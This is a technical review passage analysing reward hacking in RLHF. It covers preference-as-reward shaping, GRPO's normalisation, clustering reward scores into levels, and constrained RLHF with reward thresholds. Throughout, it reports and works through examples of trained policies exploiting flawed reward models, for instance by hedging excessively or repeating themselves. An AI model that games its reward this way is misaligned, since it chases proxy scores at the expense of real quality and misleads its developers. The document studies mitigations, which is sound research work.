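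These calculations do not come from the paper, but one of its experiments is consistent with them. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 under the unshaped reward lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. The table therefore compares PAR with PPO at a KL weight that was too low for this reward model. Shen and colleagues used 0.05, ten times the weight here. The weight was also too low for the log-sigmoid run, since the lowest that Wang and colleagues used with that transform for helpfulness was about 0.02.

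Fu and colleagues report one comparison that partly answers this objection. PAR and the run with a KL weight of 0.1 reached similar proxy rewards, and PAR had the higher win rate throughout. Because the proxy rewards were similar, this is better evidence for PAR than its 70-point lead over the unshaped reward. Tuning the KL weight separately for each method would show how much of PAR's advantage remains.

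### A second epoch, and scores above 0.8

The researchers then trained the three best methods for two epochs. The win rates of min-max and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high. The decline of min-max fits the view that it works mainly as a stronger KL penalty, delaying exploitation of the reward model without preventing it.

They also compared the reward model's predictions with DeepSeek-V3's judgements. The *preference score*, σ(r − r_ref), is the predicted chance that the policy's response beats the reference. Below about 0.8, this score matched the actual win rate well under every reward-shaping method. Above 0.8, the win rate fell suddenly. A preference score of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference response, so the proxy point, beyond which more proxy reward means less quality, is surprisingly close to where training starts.

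Methods that changed the reward model showed no such match at any score. WARM still produced the third-best policy, so a reward model can be useful for training even when its predicted win rates are wrong.

PAR avoided the fall because its policies did not push the preference score as high as the others did, even though PAR maximises that score. The explanation must be the speed of training, because at a preference score of 0.8 PAR's curve still has 64% of its maximum slope, which gives the policy a clear incentive to raise the score further. The incentive becomes weak only at scores of around 0.95 and above, where the slope falls below a fifth of its maximum.

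The optimal policy under PAR would still exploit the reward model. A sound answer that scores three points above the reference gets a PAR reward of 0.953, and an exploit that scores ten points above the reference gets 0.99995. At a KL weight of 0.005, this difference multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the sound answer by about 13,000, compared with the SFT model. The raw reward would multiply them by e^1400, so PAR makes the incentive to exploit much weaker. But an exploit that the SFT model produces once in a thousand responses would still become more common than the sound answer if training reached the optimum.

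Late exploitation did occur in one run, when Fu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PAR on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The win rate stayed above 60% between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, then fell towards the end of the epoch. They suspect that the sigmoid was approaching its upper limit by then. PAR kept a high win rate for the whole epoch with Gemma2-2B on the same data and with Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback.

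### The best checkpoint and the last one

The benchmark table gives each method's score at the end of the first epoch. By then, the policy trained on the unshaped reward had been getting worse for some time. A developer who tested checkpoints during training would have kept an earlier one, and the researchers did measure win rates every tenth of an epoch.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is a longer period of training in which stopping gives a good policy. The difference between 0.1% and 70.8% therefore mostly measures how much worse the policy is when training stops at the wrong time. This matters because evaluations are expensive, and a run that peaks and collapses between two of them leaves no good checkpoint. But the table doesn't show that PAR leads to better answers than an unshaped reward with well-timed stopping.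 Gao, Schulman and Hilton earlier drew a similar conclusion about the KL penalty.

The paper also proposes using the reward itself to decide when to stop training. Unlike an unshaped proxy reward, a PAR reward has to level off, and the plateau can serve as a signal to stop. This signal requires no extra computation or outside judge.

However, a plateau only shows that the policy has little more reward to gain, not where the reward model stops being accurate. If a reward model becomes unreliable at a preference score of 0.8, stopping at the plateau works well when the curve levels off at 0.75 but is too late when it levels off at 0.95. The learning rate and KL weight affect where the plateau occurs, so a developer would need to check the plateau against an outside evaluation at least once for each reward model.

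Runs with one to ten reference responses had similar proxy rewards and win rates, so PAR needs only one extra response generated and scored per prompt. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, needed several references to get the full benefit of centring. The sigmoid may be less sensitive to a noisy reference because an error of a point or two barely changes the output where the curve is flat. Runs without a reference did much worse than runs with one, as Wang and colleagues had found for the log-sigmoid.

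### Other models and algorithms

PAR's advantage depends on the training algorithm. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, so there is no score to shape. An online version of DPO generates two responses and uses a reward model to choose the better one. PAR cannot change that choice, because a strictly increasing transform keeps the two scores in the same order. DPO did best for some of the models in the paper, so a developer who chooses PAR over an unshaped reward may still be missing the best method.

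PAR had little or no advantage over the unshaped reward when the policy was trained with GRPO. With Qwen3-4B, the policy trained on the unshaped reward had a win rate of 0.84 and the PAR policy 0.81. This difference is about one standard error on the paper's test set of 256 prompts, so the two may be equally good. With Gemma2-2B, PAR did slightly better than the unshaped reward for a while, then both runs declined.

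In the Gemma2-2B runs, the proxy reward fell together with the win rate. Fu and colleagues conclude from this that GRPO did not lead to reward hacking, and credit its normalisation of the scores. A policy that gets worse by both measures has not exploited the reward model, but it has still failed, and the falling proxy reward suggests that the optimisation had become unstable. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with a learned judge and saw reward hacking at every KL weight they tried, so GRPO does not prevent exploitation in general.

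Researchers have begun to include PAR in other comparisons. *GEOALIGN* (2026), which proposes a way to select responses for training, uses PAR and plain GRPO as baselines. No one seems to have independently repeated the full PPO comparison with several random seeds yet, which is needed because the results at the top of the table are close.

### How GRPO can undo a bounded reward

GRPO normalises scores within each group, so any linear transform with a positive slope cancels out. If every score r becomes a·r + b, the group's mean μ becomes a·μ + b and its standard deviation s becomes a·s, so the advantage is still (r − μ)/s. The unshaped, standardised and min-max rewards therefore produced similar curves in the Gemma2-2B runs with GRPO.

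Under PPO, training collapsed without min-max and reached a 67% win rate with it, whereas under GRPO min-max made almost no difference. This supports the explanation that min-max works by shrinking the reward relative to the KL penalty and making returns easier for the critic to predict. GRPO has no critic, and the researchers' code adds the KL penalty separately, after the division.

PAR is nonlinear, so the division doesn't cancel it completely, but it can still restore differences that the sigmoid had flattened. The numbers that follow are derived from the formulas, not measured. Suppose GRPO samples two groups of five responses, the group size used in the paper. In the first group, four responses score one point below the reference, and the fifth, an ordinary improvement, scores one point above it. In the second, four sound answers score four points above the reference, and the fifth,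 an exploit, scores ten points above it.

| Scores relative to the reference | Reward | Advantage of the fifth response, no division | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 | Raw | 1.6 | 2 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 | PAR | 0.37 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 10 | Raw | 4.8 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 10 | PAR | 0.014 | 2 |

Without division by the standard deviation, PAR makes the ordinary improvement count about 26 times as much as the exploit, whereas the raw reward makes the exploit count three times as much as the improvement. After the division, the improvement and the exploit both have an advantage of 2 with either reward. In the exploit's group, the PAR rewards are 0.982 and 0.99995. Their standard deviation is 0.007, so dividing by it turns a negligible difference into a large advantage. Adding a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero would reduce this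 effect only if the constant is not much smaller than 0.007.

Some of the flattening survives if the group also contains weak answers. Suppose two weak answers score two points below the reference, two sound answers score four points above it and an exploit scores ten points above it. With the raw reward, each sound answer has an advantage of 0.27 and the exploit has 1.60. With PAR, the advantages are 0.80 and 0.84, so the exploit's lead nearly disappears because the weak answers keep the standard deviation large. As training makes weak answers rarer, more groups consist entirely of responses on the flat part of the curve, and the protection disappears when the policy is most likely to find exploits.

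The division does protect against extreme scores. In a group of five, no advantage can exceed 2, so a single huge reward can't dominate an update. This may partly explain what Fu and colleagues saw in their GRPO runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues instead that standardising within a group is a cause of reward hacking, because it ignores how reliable the scores are and amplifies unreliable ones. The derivation is consistent with both views, since the division shrinks very large differences and enlarges very small ones, and a bounded reward produces many very small differences once the policy is good.

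A developer who wants to combine PAR with group sampling can leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Ackermann and colleagues did. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calls this variant Dr. GRPO. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the division was left out to avoid biased gradient estimates, but leaving it out also preserves a bound on the reward, as the column without division shows.

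PPO's standardisation of advantages poses a smaller risk because it pools responses to many prompts. If all the responses to one prompt are on the flat part of the curve, that prompt contributes little, as long as the batch also contains prompts where the policy can still improve.

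## Turning reward scores into a few levels

A sigmoid makes the differences between high scores very small, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make them large again. Division can't enlarge a difference of zero, so responses with exactly equal rewards stay equal. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) create such ties by sorting the responses to each prompt into a few levels and giving all responses on one level the same reward.

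### Different scores for equally good answers

They target *oversensitivity*, the tendency of a reward model to give different scores to equally good responses. In one of their examples, correct answers to a question about Wimbledon get widely different scores. Something other than correctness, perhaps wording or length, must produce those differences, and training pushes the policy towards it. With GRPO, this happens even when the differences are small.

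Viswanathan and colleagues judge a reward model by two numbers, both of which depend on a tolerance ε:

- *Discriminative ability* is the chance that the better of two responses scores more than ε higher than the other.
- *Specificity* is the chance that the scores of two equally good responses differ by less than ε. Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity.

Accuracy over all pairs of responses is a weighted average of discriminative ability and specificity. The weight on specificity is the share of pairs in which both responses are equally good. Ordinary benchmarks pair a preferred response with a rejected one, so that share is zero and they measure only discriminative ability. A reward model can score 100% on such a benchmark and still never give two equally good responses the same score.

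### What a threshold gains in theory

Suppose every response is either good or bad, and the average good score is one unit above the average bad score. Each score includes an independent error drawn uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2. Every good response then scores above every bad one, so the ranking is perfect.

The difference between two such errors is smaller than ε with probability ε(2 − ε), which is the specificity of the raw score. A good response leads a bad one by 1 plus the difference between their errors, and this lead exceeds ε with probability 1 − ε²/2, which is the discriminative ability. Their average is

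1/2 + ε − (3/4)ε².

It peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. A binary reward that gives 1 above the midpoint of the two average scores and 0 below it puts every good response on one level and every bad response on the other, and both of its numbers are 1.

This comparison depends on the errors being exactly as wide as the gap. If the errors were at most half as wide as the gap, the raw score would also reach 1 on both measures at a suitable tolerance. If they were wider than the gap, good and bad scores would overlap and no threshold could separate them.

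The threshold must also be in the right place. If it is a distance δ above the halfway point, a share δ of the good responses falls below it. With equal numbers of good and bad pairs, the average of the two measures drops to 1 − δ + δ²/2, and the threshold no longer outperforms the raw score once δ exceeds about 18% of the gap. A single threshold for all prompts would often be off by more than that, because each prompt's scores have their own offset.

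Viswanathan and colleagues prove that with normally distributed errors, the halfway threshold still has the higher average at every tolerance below 1, though the lead can be small. When the gap is twice the standard deviation of the error, the threshold averages 0.72 and the raw score, at its best tolerance, averages 0.68. The threshold orders only 71% of good-bad pairs correctly, compared with 92% for the raw ranking. But most of the pairs it fails to order correctly are ties, which don't train the policy to prefer the worse answer. The threshold puts the bad response ahead in only 2.5% of pairs, compared with 8% for the raw ranking.

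### From scores to levels

In practice nobody knows the average good and bad scores for a prompt, or whether two levels are enough. The algorithm, *reward clustering*, looks for the levels within each group of responses:

1. Score each response.
2. Score it four more times with *dropout*, which randomly switches off 2% of the reward model's network on each pass. The standard deviation of these four scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty, a technique known as Monte Carlo dropout.
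3. For every pair of responses, compute the probability that their true scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. If m is the gap between the two scores and s² the sum of their two variances, this probability is Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. Merge responses into clusters, but only where every pair in the cluster has a probability above a second setting, p*. Requiring this of every pair stops a chain of near neighbours from joining two distant scores.
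5. Rank the clusters by average score and use the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on as rewards.

Each prompt's offset cancels, as it does in GRPO, but the scale of the scores matters. Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 for two of their reward models, 5 for another and 0.08 for the fourth, with p* at 0.6 or 0.8. They chose these values using only 13 handwritten prompts.

Oddly, when p* is above 0.5, greater uncertainty (a larger s) in step 3 can prevent a merge but never cause one. With Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8, two responses with no uncertainty merge if their scores are less than 10 points apart. If each score has a standard deviation of 3, they must be within about 6.4 points, and at a standard deviation of 6 even two identical scores stay apart. So Δ probably has the most influence on which responses merge. That would explain why raising the number of dropout passes from 3 to 12 changed almost nothing,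 a result that surprised the researchers.

Dropout can also miss the errors that matter most. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that policies exploit regions where a reward model is confident and wrong. The four scores may agree closely in those regions.

### Prompts with several right answers

The "Ties" part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 has prompts with one or more good responses and at least three bad ones, so it can measure specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues tested four open reward models on it, treating two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread for that prompt. They compared clustering with four alternatives: the raw score, clipping the 20% of scores in the tails, a threshold at the median, and an "ensemble" that averages four dropout passes. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity, in percent.

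| Reward | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 99.2 / 42.4 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 97.0 / 41.4 | 93.3 / 35.4 |
| Clipped tails | 99.0 / 44.2 | 98.0 / 43.4 | 92.9 / 33.9 | 93.0 / 33.1 |
| Ensemble | 99.2 / 42.2 | 98.1 / 44.2 | 94.7 / 32.0 | 93.6 / 34.8 |
| Median threshold | 67.6 / 60.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 |
| Clustered | 97.4 / 52.5 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

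All four models rank well but separate more than half of the equally good pairs. Clustering has the best average of the two measures for every model, but it lowers discriminative ability by anywhere from about 2 points for the Skywork models to 14 for GRM. The gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain, because an appendix table gives the clustered score only 98.2 and 43.6 with the same four passes, hardly better than the raw score. Different values of Δ or p* might explain the difference between the two results.

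RewardBench 2's accuracy measure requires every good response to outscore every bad one, so the ties created by clustering lower it. Accuracy falls from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. A developer who picked reward models by this measure would reject the clustered versions.

The median threshold does badly because it always cuts the group in half. If three quarters of the responses are good, even a perfect ranking puts a third of the good responses on the lower level with all the bad ones, so its discriminative ability is only 67%.

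The ensemble's failure is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained reward models, which differ from one another much more than four dropout passes do. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that any reward averaged over dropout is another fixed reward function, which a policy can exploit like any other. The paper also reports that image models still collapsed with dropout rates above 95%.

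### A reward model that likes hedging

To test whether levels reduce exploitation during training, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the training pairs contained one response that followed a checkable instruction and one that didn't. In the rest, both responses were equally correct, but the preferred one contained hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These spurious pairs made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another.

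Policies trained on the raw scores improved at following instructions at first, then got worse. When 20% of the pairs were spurious, they learned to hedge excessively. One policy answered a riddle with "casino", and by step 112 it attached "possibly" to most of its clauses. The policy trained on levels hedged less, and its answer to the riddle didn't change between steps 64 and 112.

This is probably because hedging builds up gradually. Each extra "possibly" raises the raw score a little, and GRPO turns that into a real advantage. With levels, a response gains only when its lead over the other responses is large enough to lift it into a higher cluster.

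Clipping the extreme scores worked well with 10% spurious pairs but failed badly with 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suspect that clipping sacrificed the main goal once hedging carried more weight. This could happen if the extreme scores mostly reflected whether a response was correct, because clipping would then shrink the score differences due to correctness but not those due to hedging.

### Training on real reward models

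The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on the four open reward models. They used 30,000 prompts about mathematics and checkable instructions and 30,000 ordinary chat requests, sampled eight responses per prompt, and ran three random seeds at each of two KL weights. A program could check the results on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions, but the reward did not use these checks. Before training, the model scored 77.3 on GSM8K, 47.2 on MATH and 77.5 on IFEval. The table gives the average MATH scores after training.

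| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Levels, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Levels, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Across all three benchmarks, levels improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significant losses in the other 14. This count favors the method because it does not treat the drop from 51.6 to 33.4 with Skywork V2 as a significant loss. One of the three runs behind that result failed, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3. In the failed run, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, a fault that also affected runs on raw scores.

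With ArmoRM, levels prevented most of a collapse that the heavier KL penalty barely reduced. But the resulting policies still did worse on MATH than the model before any training, so a developer would have been better off not using this reward model. With GRM, the KL penalty helped more than levels did. Raising β improved the result with raw scores by 9 points, while using levels at the lower β improved it by 6.4. Adding levels at the higher β gained only another half a point. These runs didn't include clipping or a median threshold, so they can't show whether a simpler limit would have done as well.

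In a comment on the paper, its lead author suggests that oversensitivity might explain why some reward models that imitate human preferences almost perfectly are bad at guiding training. The four models' raw MATH results are inconclusive on this, because they follow the order of specificity exactly at β = 0.01 but the order of discriminative ability at β = 0.05.

### When a whole group lands on one level

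If all eight responses to a prompt get the same level, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. This is right if the responses are equally good, but otherwise the policy loses a chance to move from adequate answers to excellent ones. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that slower learning may lower the best result a policy reaches.

A fixed binary threshold shows this problem most clearly. If each response passes with probability p, all eight responses in a group get the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 66% at p = 0.05. A policy therefore learns least from prompts it almost always fails or almost always passes. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this its most frequent failure and advises using binary rewards only for true pass-or-fail tasks on which the model already sometimes succeeds.

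*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to discrete rewards so that tied responses get different scores again. With the noise, GRPO matched its ordinary performance in about a tenth of the training steps and did 4% better when trained for about as long. Unlike the errors of an oversensitive reward model, such as a consistent bias towards hedging, fresh noise favours a different response each time and averages out, so a policy can't learn to exploit it.

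Separate evidence supports ties for learned rewards. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic dialogue, started from the estimated probability that a response beats a reference answer, the same kind of quantity that PAR uses. With a scalar reward model, turning this probability into a discrete reward delayed reward hacking and gave better results than using the probability directly. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to judge which answer is better than to estimate the probability that one is better.

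Four more passes through the reward model increased training time by only 15%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* avoids clustering by training the reward model to predict a distribution over a fixed set of ratings. Unlike clustering, which works with an existing reward model, that approach requires a new one.

### Exploits that reach the top level

Clustering limits an exploit only if the exploit scores close to sound answers. The following advantages come from GRPO's formula, not from measurements. Suppose three weak answers score −10, four sound answers score 10, and the eighth response is an exploit. The example sets Δ to 10 and ignores the dropout uncertainty.

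| Exploit's score | Reward | Advantage of each sound answer | Advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Raw | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 14 | Levels | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 40 | Raw | 0.24 | 2.14 |
| 40 | Levels | 0.38 | 1.89 |
| 40 | Ceiling of 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At a score of 14, the exploit shares the top level with the sound answers, so training favors neither, much as it would under a ceiling that both reach. At 40, the exploit is alone in the top level and keeps most of its lead. If the other seven responses were all sound answers scoring 10, its advantage would be 2.65 with either raw scores or levels, the largest possible in a group of eight. Levels therefore don't replace a ceiling, though a developer could apply a ceiling first and then cluster the scores.

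Ties also hide small losses of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes policies that exploit a judge's failure to detect repetition. The repetition score of a small Qwen model rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training on a judge's rubric scores. A large Δ can have the same effect, because a response that is slightly more repetitive than the others stays on their level and gets the same reward.

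Once most responses contain the same exploit, comparing them with one another no longer reveals it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that habits favoured by a preference model spread to most responses in clinical counselling and creative writing. During training, they had a language model read samples of the policy's output and write penalties for these habits, which a judge then applied to every response. This kept training useful for longer and improved results on outside benchmarks. Such a penalty can score responses that share an exploit below a sound answer, whereas a tie gives them the same score.

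## Training towards reward thresholds: constrained RLHF

A developer can set a target for the policy's average score instead of changing the reward for each response, as ceilings, sigmoids and levels do. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured the score at which quality started to fall, then trained the policy to reach that score and stay there.

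Constrained RLHF is designed for rewards that add up several components, such as helpfulness and safety. Each component may stop tracking quality at a different score, so no single stopping time suits all of them. The best weights for the sum also depend on how long training lasts.

### Measuring the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the proxy points in a small dialogue task. The policy was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which read a few turns of a conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and wrote the next one. Two rewards compared its reply with what the person in the dataset had said next:

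- *METEOR* measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing.
- *Intent* is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

The gold score was the average of six other text metrics, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Three measured word overlap with the human reply, and three measured diversity and length. The researchers picked these metrics because they fell when either reward rose too far, and were not trying to imitate human judgement. The experiments therefore test whether a method can avoid pushing the rewards past a known point where the gold score starts to fall, and provide little evidence about whether people would like the replies.

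To find each reward's proxy point, they ran PPO on that reward alone, with five random seeds and no KL penalty, and plotted the gold score against the reward. For both rewards, the gold score rose and then fell. The proxy point is the reward value at which the gold score peaked.

Each run traces a path across the plane of intent and METEOR scores, and the highest gold score on that path may not be the highest on the whole plane. The researchers therefore pooled the measurements from all ten runs, 20 per run, and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface that predicts the gold score from both rewards. They ignored regions with little data. The surface peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. These values differed from the proxy points found separately, and none of the runs had reached the predicted peak.

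Fitting the surface to only five measurements per run still put the peak in the same corner of the plane. But that leaves about 50 measurements for a polynomial with up to 66 coefficients, so the data can't determine the peak's exact location.

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference between the joint and separate proxy points to correlation between the rewards. Correlation can cause this difference, because training on intent also changes the METEOR score and so alters the path that training takes through the plane of the two scores. An interaction in the gold measure could also cause it, if the best intent score depends on the METEOR score. Testing their explanation would require several pairs of rewards with different correlations, but the experiment had only one pair.

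### From thresholds to learned weights

Let v_i be the policy's average reward on component i, and θ_i its threshold. The constrained problem is to choose the policy that maximises

v₀ subject to v_i ≥ θ_i for every component i,

where v₀ is the average of some main objective. The standard way to solve such a problem gives each constraint a *Lagrange multiplier* μ_i, a weight that training adjusts:

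L(π, μ) = v₀ + Σ μ_i · (v_i − θ_i).

The policy tries to raise L, while the multipliers, which can't go below zero, move to lower it. Training alternates between two updates. PPO first improves the policy on the main objective plus the components, weighted by the current multipliers. Each multiplier then changes by a step size η times the amount by which its component misses the threshold:

μ_i ← μ_i + η · (θ_i − v_i).

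If a component scores below its threshold, its weight grows until the policy starts to improve its score. Once the score passes the threshold, the weight shrinks. To hold the score exactly at the threshold, the weight may also become negative, so that the policy loses reward for scoring higher.

These updates were unstable in practice, so the researchers passed each multiplier through a function that keeps its weight within limits. For exact targets they used tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. With two components, PPO trains on

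(2 − w₁ − w₂) · A₀ + w₁ · A₁ + w₂ · A₂, where w_i = tanh(μ_i)

and each A is the advantage computed from one reward. The multiplier's update gains a factor of 1 − w_i², the slope of tanh.

For example, suppose the main objective is to stay close to the reference model, the step size is 10, and the METEOR multiplier is 0.5. The policy averages 0.20 on METEOR, below the threshold of 0.23. The current weight is tanh(0.5) = 0.46, so the multiplier rises by 10 · 0.03 · 0.79 = 0.24, from 0.5 to 0.74, and the weight rises to 0.63. Intent is slightly above its threshold, and its multiplier starts at 0.1.

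| | Average score | Threshold | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Intent | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Closeness to the reference model | | | 1.44 | 1.47 |

After the update, PPO works harder on METEOR and begins to push intent down.

The slope factor slows the update when a weight is near its limit. At a multiplier of 2, the weight is 0.96, and overshooting the threshold by 0.03 lowers the weight by only about 0.0015. At a multiplier of 0.5, the same overshoot lowers it by 0.2. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, which makes an optimiser continue in its recent direction, also kept weights high for too long, so they used very little of it. They measured the constraints with rewards the policy had earned, because the critic's early predictions were too inaccurate to show whether the policy had met a threshold.

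Ordinary PPO with an adaptive KL penalty works in a similar way, raising the penalty's weight when the divergence exceeds a target and lowering it when the divergence falls short. It maximizes reward at a fixed divergence, whereas reward thresholds fix the rewards and let the divergence vary.

### At least, at most or exactly the threshold

Moskovitz and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with four ways of using the thresholds.

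| Method | Objective | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise the weighted sum of rewards | KL divergence within a limit |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from the thresholds | None |
| μ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence | Each reward at least its threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum of rewards | Each reward at most its threshold, KL divergence within a limit |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence | Each reward exactly its threshold |

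μ-PPO and ξ-PPO need the thresholds because a policy that only minimised KL divergence would never move away from the reference model. In μ-PPO, nothing directly holds a reward down, so if raising METEOR to its threshold also raises intent, intent can pass its proxy point. In ξ-PPO, intent then gets a negative weight, which pushes it back towards that point.

All-PPO trains the policy to maximise a sum while its constraints limit how far each part of that sum can rise. Moskovitz and colleagues call such objectives "paradoxical" and expected them to make training less stable. In the version they posted in 2023, All-PPO had no KL limit.

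PPO-SAT's published pseudocode squares the distance between each response's reward and the threshold without averaging the rewards first, which creates a problem the paper does not discuss. The intent reward is always 0 or 1, so with a threshold of 0.48, a reply with the right intent has a squared distance of 0.27 and one with the wrong intent has 0.23. If the code follows the pseudocode, PPO-SAT slightly rewards the policy for getting the intent wrong. Its results are therefore weak evidence against simple penalties for missing a target.

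### Results on dialogue

Each main run lasted 128,000 steps, and the researchers ran each method with five seeds. PPO and PPO-SAT need fixed weights for the two rewards. The researchers chose these weights using ten runs of each method, the same number they had used to find the proxy points.

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO achieved the best gold scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did worse than both, and its multipliers oscillated strongly. The rewards behaved as intended. ξ-PPO brought both close to their thresholds, All-PPO kept both below, and μ-PPO reached both but let intent continue to rise, which may explain its slightly lower final score.

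The gains were modest, with all five methods scoring between roughly 0.58 and 0.70 on the gold measure. The ten tuning runs for PPO varied only the reward weights and kept the KL target at 0.5. Gold scores in this task also rose and fell with KL divergence, so a better KL target might have closed part of the gap.

Sample replies show that a gold score in this range is a weak indicator of quality. In one conversation, a doctor tells a patient, "I'll have to examine you." The human reply was "Ok, go ahead." The μ-PPO policy generated "What's wrong with your food?" and scored 0.67, while PPO's equally odd reply scored 0.64. The ξ-PPO policy scored 0.70 for a reply in the doctor's role, with questions about the condition and a fever.

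The researchers then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO was more stable overall, which supports their argument that fixed weights suit only one training duration. But one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the usual training time. Its METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its gold score dropped.

Raising or lowering both thresholds by 10% made ξ-PPO worse. Lower thresholds gave faster progress at first, because the policy met them sooner and could then return towards the reference model, but the gold score levelled off lower. With higher thresholds, the policy ignored KL divergence and raised the rewards past the point where they were useful. This happened because the increase took the thresholds from 0.48 and 0.23 to 0.53 and 0.25, at or beyond the edge of the region that the researchers had plotted. If the policy can't reach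 a threshold, that threshold's weight keeps rising towards 1, and when both weights are close to 1, the weight on KL divergence, 2 − w₁ − w₂, is close to zero.

The joint proxy points also gave a better policy than the separately measured ones. This result and the 10% test show that the method depends on accurate thresholds, which a developer can find only by measuring gold reward.

### Searching for thresholds within one run

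Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which searches for the peak of a function without computing its slope. With two rewards, the method keeps three pairs of thresholds. The code trains towards each pair with ξ-PPO, measures the gold score, and then replaces the pair with the lowest score by moving it across the midpoint of the other two.

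Suppose the two better pairs of intent and METEOR thresholds are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.48, 0.22), and the worst is (0.42, 0.18). The midpoint of the better pairs is (0.47, 0.21), so the new candidate is (0.52, 0.24). If the candidate is the best pair so far, the search tests a point further in that direction. If it is bad, the search tests a point closer to the midpoint, and if that also fails, the search moves the other pairs towards the best one.

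Unreachable thresholds might take up the whole run, so the researchers started with pairs of thresholds close to GPT-2's initial scores. They gave each candidate pair at most an eighth of the run and reused earlier gold measurements for pairs within 5% of one another.

This variant, NM-PPO, achieved strong gold scores in 256,000 steps. A ξ-PPO run and the ten runs needed to find its thresholds together take about 1.4 million steps. One NM-PPO search found the overall peak of the fitted surface, but another ended at a local peak. The search could also miss a region of high quality that the policy passes through on its way to the next thresholds, because it measures gold reward only when the policy reaches them.

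The researchers warn that few pairs of thresholds were feasible in this task, so one of the initial pairs might already have been good. They also tried adding a third reward, BLEU, which is another measure of word overlap. NM-PPO again beat PPO, with one-third of the total training steps. But BLEU is one of the six metrics in the gold measure, so unless the researchers removed BLEU from that measure, both methods were training partly on it.

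### What a target for the average allows

The constraint applies to the average reward over prompts and responses. It does not limit the score of any single response, so a policy can meet its target exactly while some of its responses exploit the reward model.

For one reward and one prompt, the policy that minimises KL divergence while keeping its average reward at θ is the optimal policy under an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1/μ, where μ is the multiplier that brings the average reward to θ. The threshold therefore determines β but doesn't change the form of the exact solution.

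In the earlier three-response example, the weak answer has a reward of 2, the sound answer 5 and the exploit 12. The reference model gives the exploit 0.01% of the time, and its average reward is 3.5. The following probabilities come from the exact solution.

| Target for the average | Weak answer | Sound answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 18.0% | 81.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 87.5% | 3.8% |
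| 6 | 4.1% | 79.8% | 16.1% |
| 4.8, after a ceiling of 5 on each response | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.02% |

A policy that always gave the sound answer would score exactly 5, yet training to a target of 5 makes the exploit 376 times more common, because its high score offsets the remaining weak answers. A ceiling on each response's score prevents this, so a developer worried about rare but extreme scores needs the ceiling with or without a target.

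A target for the average reward works even for a reward such as intent, which takes only the values 0 and 1. A target of 0.48 means that 48% of replies should match the human's intent. A ceiling of 0.48 on each reply's reward is useless here because it only multiplies the reward by 0.48.

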